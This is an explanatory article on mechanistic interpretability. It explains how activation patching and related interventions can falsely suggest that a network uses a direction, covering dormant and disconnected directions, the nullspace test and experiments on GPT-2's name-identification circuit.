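# When changing a network's activations gives false evidence about what the network uses

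## How changing an activation became evidence of use

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. One of its main tools is the intervention, in which a researcher changes some of the network's internal numbers partway through a run and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. If the output differs, researchers usually conclude that the network uses the part they changed. That conclusion can be wrong because the change may put the network into an internal state that no real input produces, or activate a pathway that real inputs leave inactive. The output then changes for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works.

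### Activations and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a list of numbers, the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers have added since:

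h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ

The attention part of each layer moves information between token positions. The MLP part, or MLP layer, works on one position at a time. It expands the activation with a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function σ to the result, and maps that back down with a second matrix W₂, the down-projection:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Single numbers in an activation often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers tend to look for directions instead. A direction is a unit vector v, and the dot product v·h measures how far the activation h extends along it. Several directions span a subspace. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a direction can stand for a concept. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

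A made-up network whose activation has only two numbers can show how the experiments work. It completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The Eiffel Tower prompt produces the activation h_A = (2, 1), and the Colosseum prompt produces h_B = (−2, −1). The rest of the network multiplies the first number by 1.5 and does not use the second. The result is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". It is +3 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and −3 for the Colosseum prompt.

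### Information present and information used

Both numbers in this network distinguish the two landmarks perfectly, but only the first affects the answer. A reader could not tell which one does from the activations alone.

For years, researchers relied on probes, which are small classifiers, often logistic regressions, that learn to predict some property from a network's activations, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) noted that early work had largely assumed the network also uses that information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this assumption can fail, using a small network designed so that a probe could read off a quantity with no influence on the output.

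Large models show the same gap. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of trials where the model had picked the wrong candidate, 37 times the chance rate. Xun's *Lagged Coupling* (2026) examined public training checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At every size, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from training step 1,000 onwards. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing the activation along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes of equal size. A direction that works well for reading a variable therefore may not work well for changing it. Xun pushed at only one place, so the models may still use the variable through another direction or layer.

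In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Removing sixteen features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped 13% of true/false answers, and removing a larger set of 54 flipped 27%. Removing sixteen features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Part of the difference arises because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly by how sensitive the answer was to them. The 6% figure is more informative, because a researcher who had only the probe's weights would have picked features much like the probe-only ones.

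Changing a property in a network's activations might show whether the network uses it when observation alone cannot. Some of the first interventions grew out of probing. Researchers altered or deleted what a probe had found and watched whether the model's predictions changed. Belinkov describes one such study that found that probes can identify features the model uses, and another that found that they do not always do so. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets out two requirements that earlier work had found hard to meet. An intervention should be complete, leaving no trace of the property for the model to recover, and selective, leaving other properties intact.

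### The interventions

Patching avoids some of that difficulty by taking its replacement values from another run of the same network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher picks two prompts that differ in one key fact, runs the first and saves its activations, then runs the second while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones. In whole-state patching, the researcher replaces the entire activation at the chosen place. Pasting (2, 1) over (−2, −1) makes the toy network complete the Colosseum prompt with "Paris". Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so this pair can show where the network handles landmarks, but not where it recognises that a sentence is about location, which it does for both prompts.

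Subspace patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction or subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for a single direction:

patched state = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The researcher measures h_A and h_B along v and shifts h_B along v by the difference, leaving its components at right angles to v unchanged. If v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·h_A = 2 and v·h_B = −2, a difference of 4, and the patched state is (−2, −1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 2.2). The logit difference rises from −3 to +0.6, and the answer changes to "Paris". Patching the second number alone gives (−2, 1) and leaves the logit difference at −3. This intervention shows that the network does not use the second number even though it carries the information, which a probe cannot show.

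Steering adds a fixed vector, scaled by a chosen strength, to the existing activation, and needs no second prompt. Clamping holds a feature or unit at a chosen value whatever the input, so the size of the change depends on the original activation. For sparse autoencoder features, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write such an edit as h′ = h + D(z′ − z), where z holds the original feature weights, z′ the edited ones, and the columns of D are the feature directions. Ablation removes the target's original activation by replacing it with zeros (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resample ablation).

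| Intervention on the Colosseum state | Resulting state | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, −1) | −3 |
| Whole-state patch from the Eiffel Tower run | (2, 1) | +3 |
| Subspace patch along v | (0.4, 2.2) | +0.6 |
| Steering along v with strength 5 | (1, 3) | +1.5 |
| Clamping v·h at 4 | (1.6, 3.8) | +2.4 |
| Zero ablation of the part along v | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.2 |

The kind of intervention limits what a result can show. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching values from a working run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether the working run's values are necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disabling one changes nothing, even when the network uses it in every ordinary run.

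Some experiments start from a hypothesis about the algorithm and check whether patches have the effects it predicts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3) it returns 6. If a researcher pastes in that location's activation from a run on (4, 5, 6), the hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patched runs whose output matches the prediction. It is coarser than the logit difference. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that on two-choice tasks the accuracy only applies a threshold to that difference. A patch that reached +0.6 in the toy network would therefore count as much as one that reached +3.

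All this assumes that the researcher knows where to patch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how the wrong choice can hide a real structure. Its example network takes two truth values, coded as 0 and 1, and outputs a positive number only when both are true. The network's two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the first unit stood for the first input, running the network on (0, 1) with that unit's value taken from a run on (1, 1) would make the output positive, but the output is about −0.26. If the researcher undoes the rotation before patching, every patch gives the predicted result.

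Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds such a rotation by training. For each pair of inputs, the hypothesis determines what output a correct patch should produce. DAS patches along a candidate subspace, compares the actual output with that target, and adjusts the subspace by gradient descent while keeping the network's own weights fixed. If the subspace has one dimension, the result is a direction v for the patching formula above. DAS therefore chooses v to produce the same effect that the experiment then measures.

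### The inference and its missing premise

The inference from these experiments is that the network uses v because changing v changed the output. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, makes the more modest claim that a patch that shifts the output towards the source answer shows the activation was sufficient in that context. Researchers often go further, and according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the field treats a larger change in the output as stronger evidence that the patched part carries the concept.

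An intervention's effect on a network's output is evidence of what the network uses only if the altered state engages the network's natural mechanism. This is the computation by which the unmodified network produces its output on real inputs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) identifies the underlying assumption that the states created by interventions are realistic for the model. It notes that researchers often leave this assumption untested, even though some experiments multiply feature values by as much as fifteen.

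The toy patch along v already puts the assumption in doubt, because it produced the state (0.4, 2.2), while the second number is 1 or −1 on the real prompts. This doesn't matter if nothing in the network depends on the second number. But suppose the network also contained a unit that activates when that number exceeds 2 and pushes the answer towards "Paris". The patch would activate this unit, although no real prompt would. The researcher would then credit v with an effect that came from a dormant pathway, which is inactive on real inputs but affects the output under an intervention.

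Researchers call the activations that real inputs produce at a given place in a network the natural distribution, and they call a state outside it off-manifold. Whole-state patching is less likely to create such a state because a real input produced the activations it pastes in, although the activations at other positions were different in that run. Subspace patching combines parts of states from two runs, and steering and clamping can change a state as much as the researcher chooses. Makelov and colleagues argue that attributing a concept to a subspace would require a patch to succeed if and only if the subspace faithfully represents the concept in the model's computation. But for a patch along a direction v to succeed, the activation along v only has to differ between the two prompts, and changing it has to be able to affect the output. A direction can meet both conditions by combining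 a component that differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output with one that can affect the output but doesn't vary across real inputs.

### Three claims about a direction

The word "uses" covers several claims, and an experiment may support one without the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish a feature that can steer sentiment from one that mediates the model's own decision about sentiment.

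The weakest claim is control, meaning that v can change the output. Any intervention that reliably changes the answer establishes control, whatever route the effect takes. Control may be enough for someone who only wants to alter a model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a feature can stay useful for this purpose after its mechanistic interpretation has failed.

Saying that the network reads v means that, in undisturbed runs on real inputs, v carries information that later parts of the network use, so variation of the usual size along v affects the output. We can infer reading from control only if we add the missing premise.

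The strongest claim is that v is the variable in the network's algorithm. This means that the value along v stands for a particular quantity, and later computation treats it as that quantity in every context. This can be false even if later computation reads v and patching gives a perfect score. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained DAS on a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Patching matched the hypothesis that the model represents the relation between the two words (such as "dog" entails "mammal") on 100% of pairs. Further analysis found that the subspace encoded the identity of each word but not the relation between them.

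Evidence that a network uses a variable has to come from what the network does next with an edited value of that variable. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to track the state of a small puzzle through a series of moves, writing down each state as it went. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit by editing the activation within a 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional residual stream, and left the written text unchanged. The model then applied the upcoming move to the edited state, giving the matching next value in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random subspaces of the same size. When they kept the edit but changed the move, the prediction changed to match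 the new move. An edit that only pushed the model towards one fixed answer would not have had this effect.

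## How a patch can activate a dormant direction

The landmark network could give a misleading result only if it had a unit with a threshold. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can also give a misleading result in a network that only multiplies and adds. They patched along the sum of a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but barely varies. This changed the output as if the network had received a different input, even though patching along either direction alone left it unchanged.

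### Disconnected and dormant directions

The formal definitions depend on how the output responds when a researcher overwrites part of the activation. Write M(x) for the network's output on input x, and M(x; U ← u) for its output when the researcher replaces the part of the activation lying in a subspace U with the value u. A single direction is a one-dimensional U. Makelov and colleagues call U disconnected if

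M(x; U ← u) = M(x) for every value u in U.

They call U dormant if two conditions hold for inputs x and y drawn from some distribution D, with u_y standing for the part of y's activation that lies in U:

M(x; U ← u_y) ≈ M(x) with high probability, and M(x; U ← u) differs substantially from M(x) for some other value u.

A dormant direction has no effect on the output at the values that inputs from D produce, but it can have an effect at other values, unlike a disconnected direction, which has none at any value. Whether a direction is dormant therefore depends on D. If D contains only sentences about landmarks, a direction that stays constant across them could still vary a great deal on other text, and the network could use it there.

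### Why the sum works when neither direction does

Suppose the activation h reaches the rest of the network only through multiplication by a matrix W. Let v_dis be a disconnected unit vector, so that W v_dis = 0, and let v_dor be a dormant unit vector at right angles to it. For simplicity, assume that the two prompts have exactly the same value along v_dor. Along v_dis they differ by

δ = v_dis·h_A − v_dis·h_B

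Patching along v_dis alone adds δ v_dis to h_B. This changes the activation, but W maps the change to zero. Patching along v_dor alone replaces a value with an identical value, so even the activation stays the same.

Now let v = (v_dis + v_dor)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives v a length of 1. The prompts differ along v by δ/√2, and all of that difference comes from v_dis. The patching formula multiplies the difference by v, which contains both directions:

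patched state = h_B + (δ/√2)v = h_B + (δ/2)v_dis + (δ/2)v_dor

W × patched state = W h_B + (δ/2)W v_dor

The patch turns a difference along the disconnected direction into a shift along the dormant one. This conversion can be complete when the activation has only two numbers. In a network that reads only the second number, with h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), the patched state is (0, 1). The patch sets the first number, which distinguished the prompts, to 0 and changes the second from 0, its value in both runs, to 1.

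Patching the whole plane that v_dis and v_dor span has no effect, because it copies each value separately and so adds only δ v_dis. Patching a subspace can therefore leave the output unchanged even when patching a single direction inside it changes the output. But patching more dimensions does not generally remove the problem. Makelov and colleagues point out that a researcher could combine v with any number of directions along which the two prompts have the same value. Those directions would add nothing to the patch, so patching the larger subspace would have the same misleading effect as patching v alone.

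v_dor doesn't have to be perfectly dormant either. If the prompts differ along v_dor by 0.1δ, patching v_dor alone shifts the activation along v_dor by 0.1δ, while patching v shifts it along v_dor by (δ + 0.1δ)/2 = 0.55δ, more than five times as far.

The mixture has its largest effect when the two directions have equal weights of 1/√2. To see why, write v = cos α v_dis + sin α v_dor, where the angle α sets the mixture. The prompts differ along v by δ cos α, and the patch moves the activation along v_dor by sin α times that difference:

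δ cos α sin α = (δ/2) sin 2α

The shift is greatest at α = 45°, where both weights equal 1/√2. Tilting v towards v_dis increases the difference between the prompts but puts less of it along v_dor, and tilting v towards v_dor does the reverse. At 30° or 60°, the shift is still 87% of the maximum, so a trained direction can come close to the largest effect even if its angle isn't exactly 45°.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a more general result for every possible direction and a single pair of prompts. It is exact in a linear network and a first-order approximation elsewhere. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the change in activation, h_A − h_B, and the gradient, which is the direction in which the logit difference rises fastest. When these two are at right angles, which is the disconnected-plus-dormant case, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction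 halfway between them changes the logit difference by half the product of their lengths. DAS trains v for its effect on the output, so when both a disconnected and a dormant direction are present, training tends to mix them.

### A three-unit network

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the construction with a network that copies a number. It multiplies its input x by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden values, then takes the dot product of those values with w₂ = (0, 2, 1):

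h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The first unit holds x, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The second unit has an output weight of 2 but is always 0 on real inputs, so it is dormant. The third unit carries x to the output.

Take an input of 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. The hidden states are h_B = (1, 0, 1) and h_A = (5, 0, 5). Along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, their values are 1/√2 and 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2. The patch gives

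(1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

| Patch from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Along (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
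| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching from x′ into x along v gives the state ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output x′. Patching the third unit gives the same output, so a researcher who looked only at outputs could not tell the two patches apart on any pair of inputs. The hypothesis that v holds the network's input would therefore have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

After the patch along v, the third unit still holds 1 and contributes 1 to the output of 5. The other 4 comes from the second unit, which contributes nothing on any real input. The output reaches 5 only because the second unit's output weight is 2. The patch adds 2, half of the difference between 5 and 1, to the second unit, and the weight doubles it to 4. With a weight of 1, the output would have been 3, and the patch would have looked like a partial success.

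The state (3, 2, 1) is off-manifold, since real inputs produce only multiples of (1, 0, 1). Patching the third unit also produces an off-manifold state, (1, 0, 5), which is slightly further from the nearest real state, at a distance of 2.83 compared with 2.45. The important difference is in the two units that affect the output, which hold 0 and 5 in (1, 0, 5), as in a real run on 5, but 2 and 1 in (3, 2, 1), a combination that no real run produces.

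The table also shows why patching the first two units together does nothing. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, so the two effects cancel. One could therefore describe the same network as having two active directions that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) connect it with the lack of preferred axes in linear algebra.

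### Why MLP layers contain both ingredients

The three-unit network has a disconnected direction and a dormant direction by design. Because of their shape, MLP layers in transformers tend to have both kinds of direction in their hidden activations, just before the down-projection W₂.

In GPT-2 small, this hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, and W₂ maps them to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. W₂ must therefore map at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions to zero, and these dimensions form its null space. Since the hidden activation affects the rest of the network only through W₂, the entire null space is disconnected. It makes up at least three-quarters of the hidden space in GPT-2 small and in any other model whose MLP layers expand the activation fourfold, which Makelov and colleagues describe as the usual ratio in popular architectures.

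The residual stream has no such set of ignored directions, because many later components read from it. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 8 that all later components ignore. The exact construction therefore isn't possible there, but Tanyel and Ayvaz's result does not require exact disconnection. A mixture can have a larger effect than whole-state patching whenever the change in activation and the gradient point in different directions.

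An MLP layer can also supply the dormant ingredient. Suppose later layers read some concept from a unit vector u in the residual stream. The MLP layer can write along u if W₂ maps some hidden vector to u. Such a vector exists for every u if W₂ has full rank, meaning that its outputs can reach every direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found that this was so in all twelve layers of GPT-2 small. The shortest such vector is W₂⁺u, where W₂⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W₂, and it satisfies

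W₂(W₂⁺u) = u

Pushing the hidden activation along W₂⁺u therefore pushes the residual stream along u. W₂⁺u has no component in the null space of W₂, so the layer's output determines how far the hidden activation extends along it. If the output doesn't vary with the concept, neither does the activation along W₂⁺u, and the direction is dormant. A layer that the network doesn't use for a task may come close to this condition, but its output could still vary with the concept in ways that later components ignore, and the activation along W₂⁺u might then vary too.

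### A layer between two communicating components

An MLP layer has many disconnected directions, but this doesn't establish that any of them varies with the concept a researcher is studying. Makelov and colleagues argue that one of them should vary with it whenever the layer is unused and lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream, which they call the "MLP-in-the-middle" case.

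Makelov and colleagues start from a simplified picture of a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. An early component writes a two-valued concept to the residual stream along u, and another component reads it several layers later. They assume that the stream's value along u separates inputs with one value of the concept from inputs with the other. They also assume that switching the stream's value along u has the same effect on the output as changing the concept in the input, and that the same u has both properties at every layer between the two components. Their last assumption is that the MLP layer in the middle plays no part in the task.

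Even an unused layer receives the residual stream, including whatever the early component wrote there. In GPT-2 small, the layer's first matrix, W₁, has full rank, so it loses no information that a linear classifier could have used. The nonlinearity that follows could scramble the concept, so experiments are needed to determine whether the concept survives into the null space of W₂.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on web text in GPT-2 small. They repeatedly sampled four token positions, took the difference between the activations at two of them and the difference at the other two, and computed the dot product of these differences. They did this before the nonlinearity, and again after the nonlinearity and a projection onto the null space. In every layer except the first, the dot products before the nonlinearity explained about 80% or more of the variance in those afterwards, so the null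 space preserved much of the geometry of the original activations. They also proved that if a transformation preserves all such dot products up to a constant positive factor, two linearly separable classes remain linearly separable. The measured match was close but not exact, so the proof makes it plausible, but doesn't guarantee, that a particular concept remains linearly separable in the null space.

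Two further tests checked whether information in the residual stream reaches the hidden activation. In the first, a linear regression on hidden activations predicted the stream's value along randomly chosen directions with an average R² of 0.71 on new data. In the second, Makelov and colleagues added or subtracted a small multiple of a random direction in the stream and trained a classifier to tell from the hidden activation which they had done. The classifier was right 83% of the time when the change was 0.1% of the stream's length, and 99.6% of the time when it was 10%. Both tests used the whole hidden activation, so some of the information may have come from the quarter of the space that affects W₂'s output. The dot-product test is therefore more direct evidence about disconnected directions.

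If the concept does survive, the layer contains a null-space direction v_dis that varies with it and a direction W₂⁺u that can write it. A patch along their normalised sum changes the layer's output by

(δ/2) × u/‖W₂⁺u‖

where ‖W₂⁺u‖ is the length of W₂⁺u and δ is again the difference between the prompts along v_dis. The later component then receives a shift along u, much as it would if the early component had written the other value. In an ordinary run, the concept travels past the MLP layer in the residual stream. In the patched run, the MLP layer adds a second signal that can outweigh the original.

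The formula also implies that the effect will be weak if the prompts differ little along v_dis, or if only a long hidden vector produces u through W₂. Makelov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, W₂ shrinks almost no direction close to zero, so W₂⁺u should rarely be extremely long. They acknowledge that the patch may still have a smaller effect than changing the concept in the input.

This reasoning requires only that the MLP layer be in the right place, that its matrices have full rank, and that its nonlinearity preserve enough information. It should therefore hold even for a layer with random weights, which has learned nothing. Makelov and colleagues tested this prediction in GPT-2 small by training a direction in such a layer. Patching along it had an even stronger effect than patching along the direction they had found in the real layer.

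The conditions that let a patch activate a dormant direction are probably common, because the circuits researchers have described are often sparse. Components that communicate can be several layers apart, with most of the MLP layers between them playing no significant role. A researcher who searched those layers one by one could find in each a direction that appears to carry the concept. Any one layer might really take part, but it would be surprising if they all did.

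Makelov and colleagues present this as an informal argument, not a proof. It makes the strong assumption that one direction keeps its meaning across all the intervening layers, and the measurements of rank and geometry come from a single small model. Even so, Wu and colleagues, who reject the label "illusion", agree that the effect "will be common". They see no reason why the activations produced by real inputs would stay out of the null space of later weights, so some of the variation in those activations will usually fall inside it.

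Later work has shown that interventions can activate dormant pathways in larger models, but not how often ordinary MLP layers provide such pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a dormant pathway into a small synthetic network and planted silent units in language models with up to seven billion parameters. Half of those units respond to directions that an intervention can reach only by moving activations off-manifold. Because Liu and Chen added the pathways themselves and patched the residual stream, their experiments do not test the prediction about unused MLP layers.

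## Experiments on name identification and factual recall

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in two models. They studied how GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) chooses between two names and how GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts. In both models, they trained a direction in an MLP layer and found that patching along it moved the output towards the other answer, while patching the layer's whole hidden activation did not.

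### The name task and its circuit

In the name task, called indirect object identification, the network completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) had already identified which parts of GPT-2 small perform this task. Most are attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each copy information from some token positions to others. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads, write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The main part of this signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Name mover heads in layers 9, 10 and 11 use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

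The position signal has only two values, so a single direction could plausibly carry it. MLP layer 8 was a natural place to look for a dormant pathway because it sits between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

Makelov and colleagues built their prompts from 216 names, 144 objects, 75 places and three sentence templates, and tested on names, objects, places and a template not used in training. GPT-2 small answered about 91% of the test prompts correctly, with an average logit difference of about 3.3 between the two names. They used DAS to train one direction in the hidden activation of MLP layer 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token.

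Each test patch used two prompts that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both, but if a patch swaps the position signal, the name movers should attend to the wrong place and copy "John". A successful patch therefore makes the model give the wrong answer.

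The main measure was the fractional drop in logit difference:

drop = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

A drop of 0% means the patch had no effect, and a drop of 100% means the two names have equal scores. Above 100%, the repeated name scores higher. A negative drop means the patch made the model favour the right answer more strongly. Makelov and colleagues also reported interchange intervention accuracy, which here is the share of patches after which the model gave the repeated name.

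### The nullspace/rowspace test

A direction v in the hidden activation of an MLP layer is the sum of two parts at right angles to each other:

v = v_null + v_row

The first part, v_null, lies in the null space of the down-projection W₂, so it is disconnected, and patching along it alone cannot change the output. The second part, v_row, lies in the row space of W₂, which contains everything in the hidden activation that can affect the output of W₂. The test patches along v, then along each part separately. If patching along v_row works about as well as patching along v, the effect does not depend on the disconnected part. If it works much less well, most of the effect of patching along v comes from a difference along v_null that the patch has turned into a shift along v_row.

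Later components can read every direction of the residual stream after layer 8, so the test needs a substitute for the null space there. The three main name mover heads, in layers 9 and 10, have query matrices that determine where they attend. Together, these matrices read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues treated those dimensions as the row space and the other 576 as the null space. This split is less strict than the one in the MLP layer because other components can still read the 576 dimensions.

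For comparison, they computed a third direction without training it on the model's output. They took the gradient of the name movers' attention, which is the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts these heads' attention from one name to the other, and averaged it over many prompts.

| What the patch replaced | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
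| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Its row-space part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Its null-space part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

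Patching along the learned MLP direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Patching along the direction without its component that W₂ maps to zero removed 13.5%.

The learned direction was also close to the equal mixture that gives the largest effect in theory. Its null-space part had a length of about 0.65 and its row-space part about 0.75, compared with 0.71 each for an exactly equal mixture. If the logit difference responds linearly to the layer's output, the patching formula and these lengths imply that a ratio of 46.7 to 13.5 means the prompts differed about six times as far along v_null as along v_row. Makelov and colleagues' plots of the activations are consistent with this, showing that v_null separated the two name orders much more clearly. The row-space part was only approximately dormant, which is why patching it alone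 still had some effect.

Wu and colleagues object to drawing causal conclusions from such plots, because activations can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little or no effect on the output. The objection is sound, but the main result comes from patching v and v_row and comparing the effects, not from the plots.

Makelov and colleagues also measured how far the MLP layer's output extended along the gradient direction, which the name movers read. In ordinary runs this value hardly depended on the order of the names. After the patch it differed sharply between the two orders, so the patch made the layer write a position signal that it does not normally write.

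### Why the residual-stream direction passed

Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned residual-stream direction that the name movers do not read, and the direction kept most of its effect. The drop in logit difference shrank from 140.7% to 127.5%, still slightly more than the 123.6% from patching the whole stream. About 91% of the direction's length lay in the 192 dimensions that the name movers read, compared with about half for a random direction.

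The DAS direction also resembled the gradient direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a typical pair of random directions in this space. This agreement is good evidence because the two directions came from different procedures. DAS used only the model's answers, while the gradient used only the attention of three heads that earlier work had identified.

Makelov and colleagues then checked which components write to the learned direction in ordinary runs. Of all the attention heads and MLP layers, only the S-inhibition heads wrote values that differed between the two name orders. MLP layer 8 did not, although patching along the learned MLP direction made it write along roughly the same direction in the residual stream.

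They also give a structural reason for the difference. Everything the model has computed at the last token by the end of layer 8 is in the residual stream, so the signal from earlier components cannot bypass a patch made there. A patch inside the MLP layer leaves the original signal in the stream and adds a second one.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search with the same model and data-generation script and found a similar pattern. A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers, while one in the MLP layer's hidden activation changed about 4%. Accuracy rose through layer 8, from about 11% in the stream entering the layer to 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% in the stream leaving it. It stayed at 0% at the input and output of the MLP layers. These results support the earlier account that attention heads write the position signal and the MLP layer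 plays no part.

Both learned directions in the table had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same place, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call an inflated effect. The gradient direction, which was not trained to change the answer, did not. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the learned residual-stream direction outperformed the gradient direction because it can influence all later heads, including backup name movers. But the training objective may also have enlarged its effect, so evidence that the direction carries the position signal does not show that the full 140.7% reflects how the network normally uses it.

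### Controls for the MLP result

For the random-weight test mentioned earlier, Makelov and colleagues scaled the random weights so that the random layer's outputs were as large as those of the real layer 8. They kept the real layer in place because replacing it with the random one could have ruined the model's text. They computed how much the patch changed the random layer's output and added only that change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference by more than the 46.7% reduction from patching the real layer.

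This is the strongest evidence that the MLP direction does not reflect something GPT-2 small learned to do in that layer. The real layer could still contribute to the task, since a layer can do so and also contain a direction of this kind.

The MLP layer might also represent name position in many dimensions, which a single direction would capture badly. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained 100-dimensional subspaces in both places. They split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. Patching the parts as separate dimensions stops a difference in one from producing a shift in the other.

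| Subspace | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8, 100 dimensions | 62% | 13% |
| The same after splitting, 200 dimensions | 17% | 2% |
| Residual stream, 100 dimensions | 190% | 89% |
| The same after splitting, 200 dimensions | 200% | 86% |

In the MLP layer, the larger subspace contained the smaller one but had less than a third of its effect. In the residual stream, splitting the subspace made little difference.

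As a last control, Makelov and colleagues tested for overfitting by training directions at every layer on a tiny dataset with two names and one template. These directions worked much better on the training prompts than on varied test prompts, so overfitting was a real risk. But in layers far from the circuit, the effect was small even on the training prompts. The main MLP result came from tests on unseen names and a new template, so memorised examples cannot explain it.

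### A large drop, but few changed answers

Wu and colleagues do not regard the MLP result as successful patching. Patching along the learned direction changed only 4.2% of answers, in a model that answers correctly more than 90% of the time. They had found accuracies of around 85% in their work on the language model Alpaca, and they interpret 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure.

They also argue that the fractional drop can exaggerate an effect. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong name the remaining 0.495. If a patch lowers the right name's probability to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. The drop can approach 100% without changing any of the model's answers.

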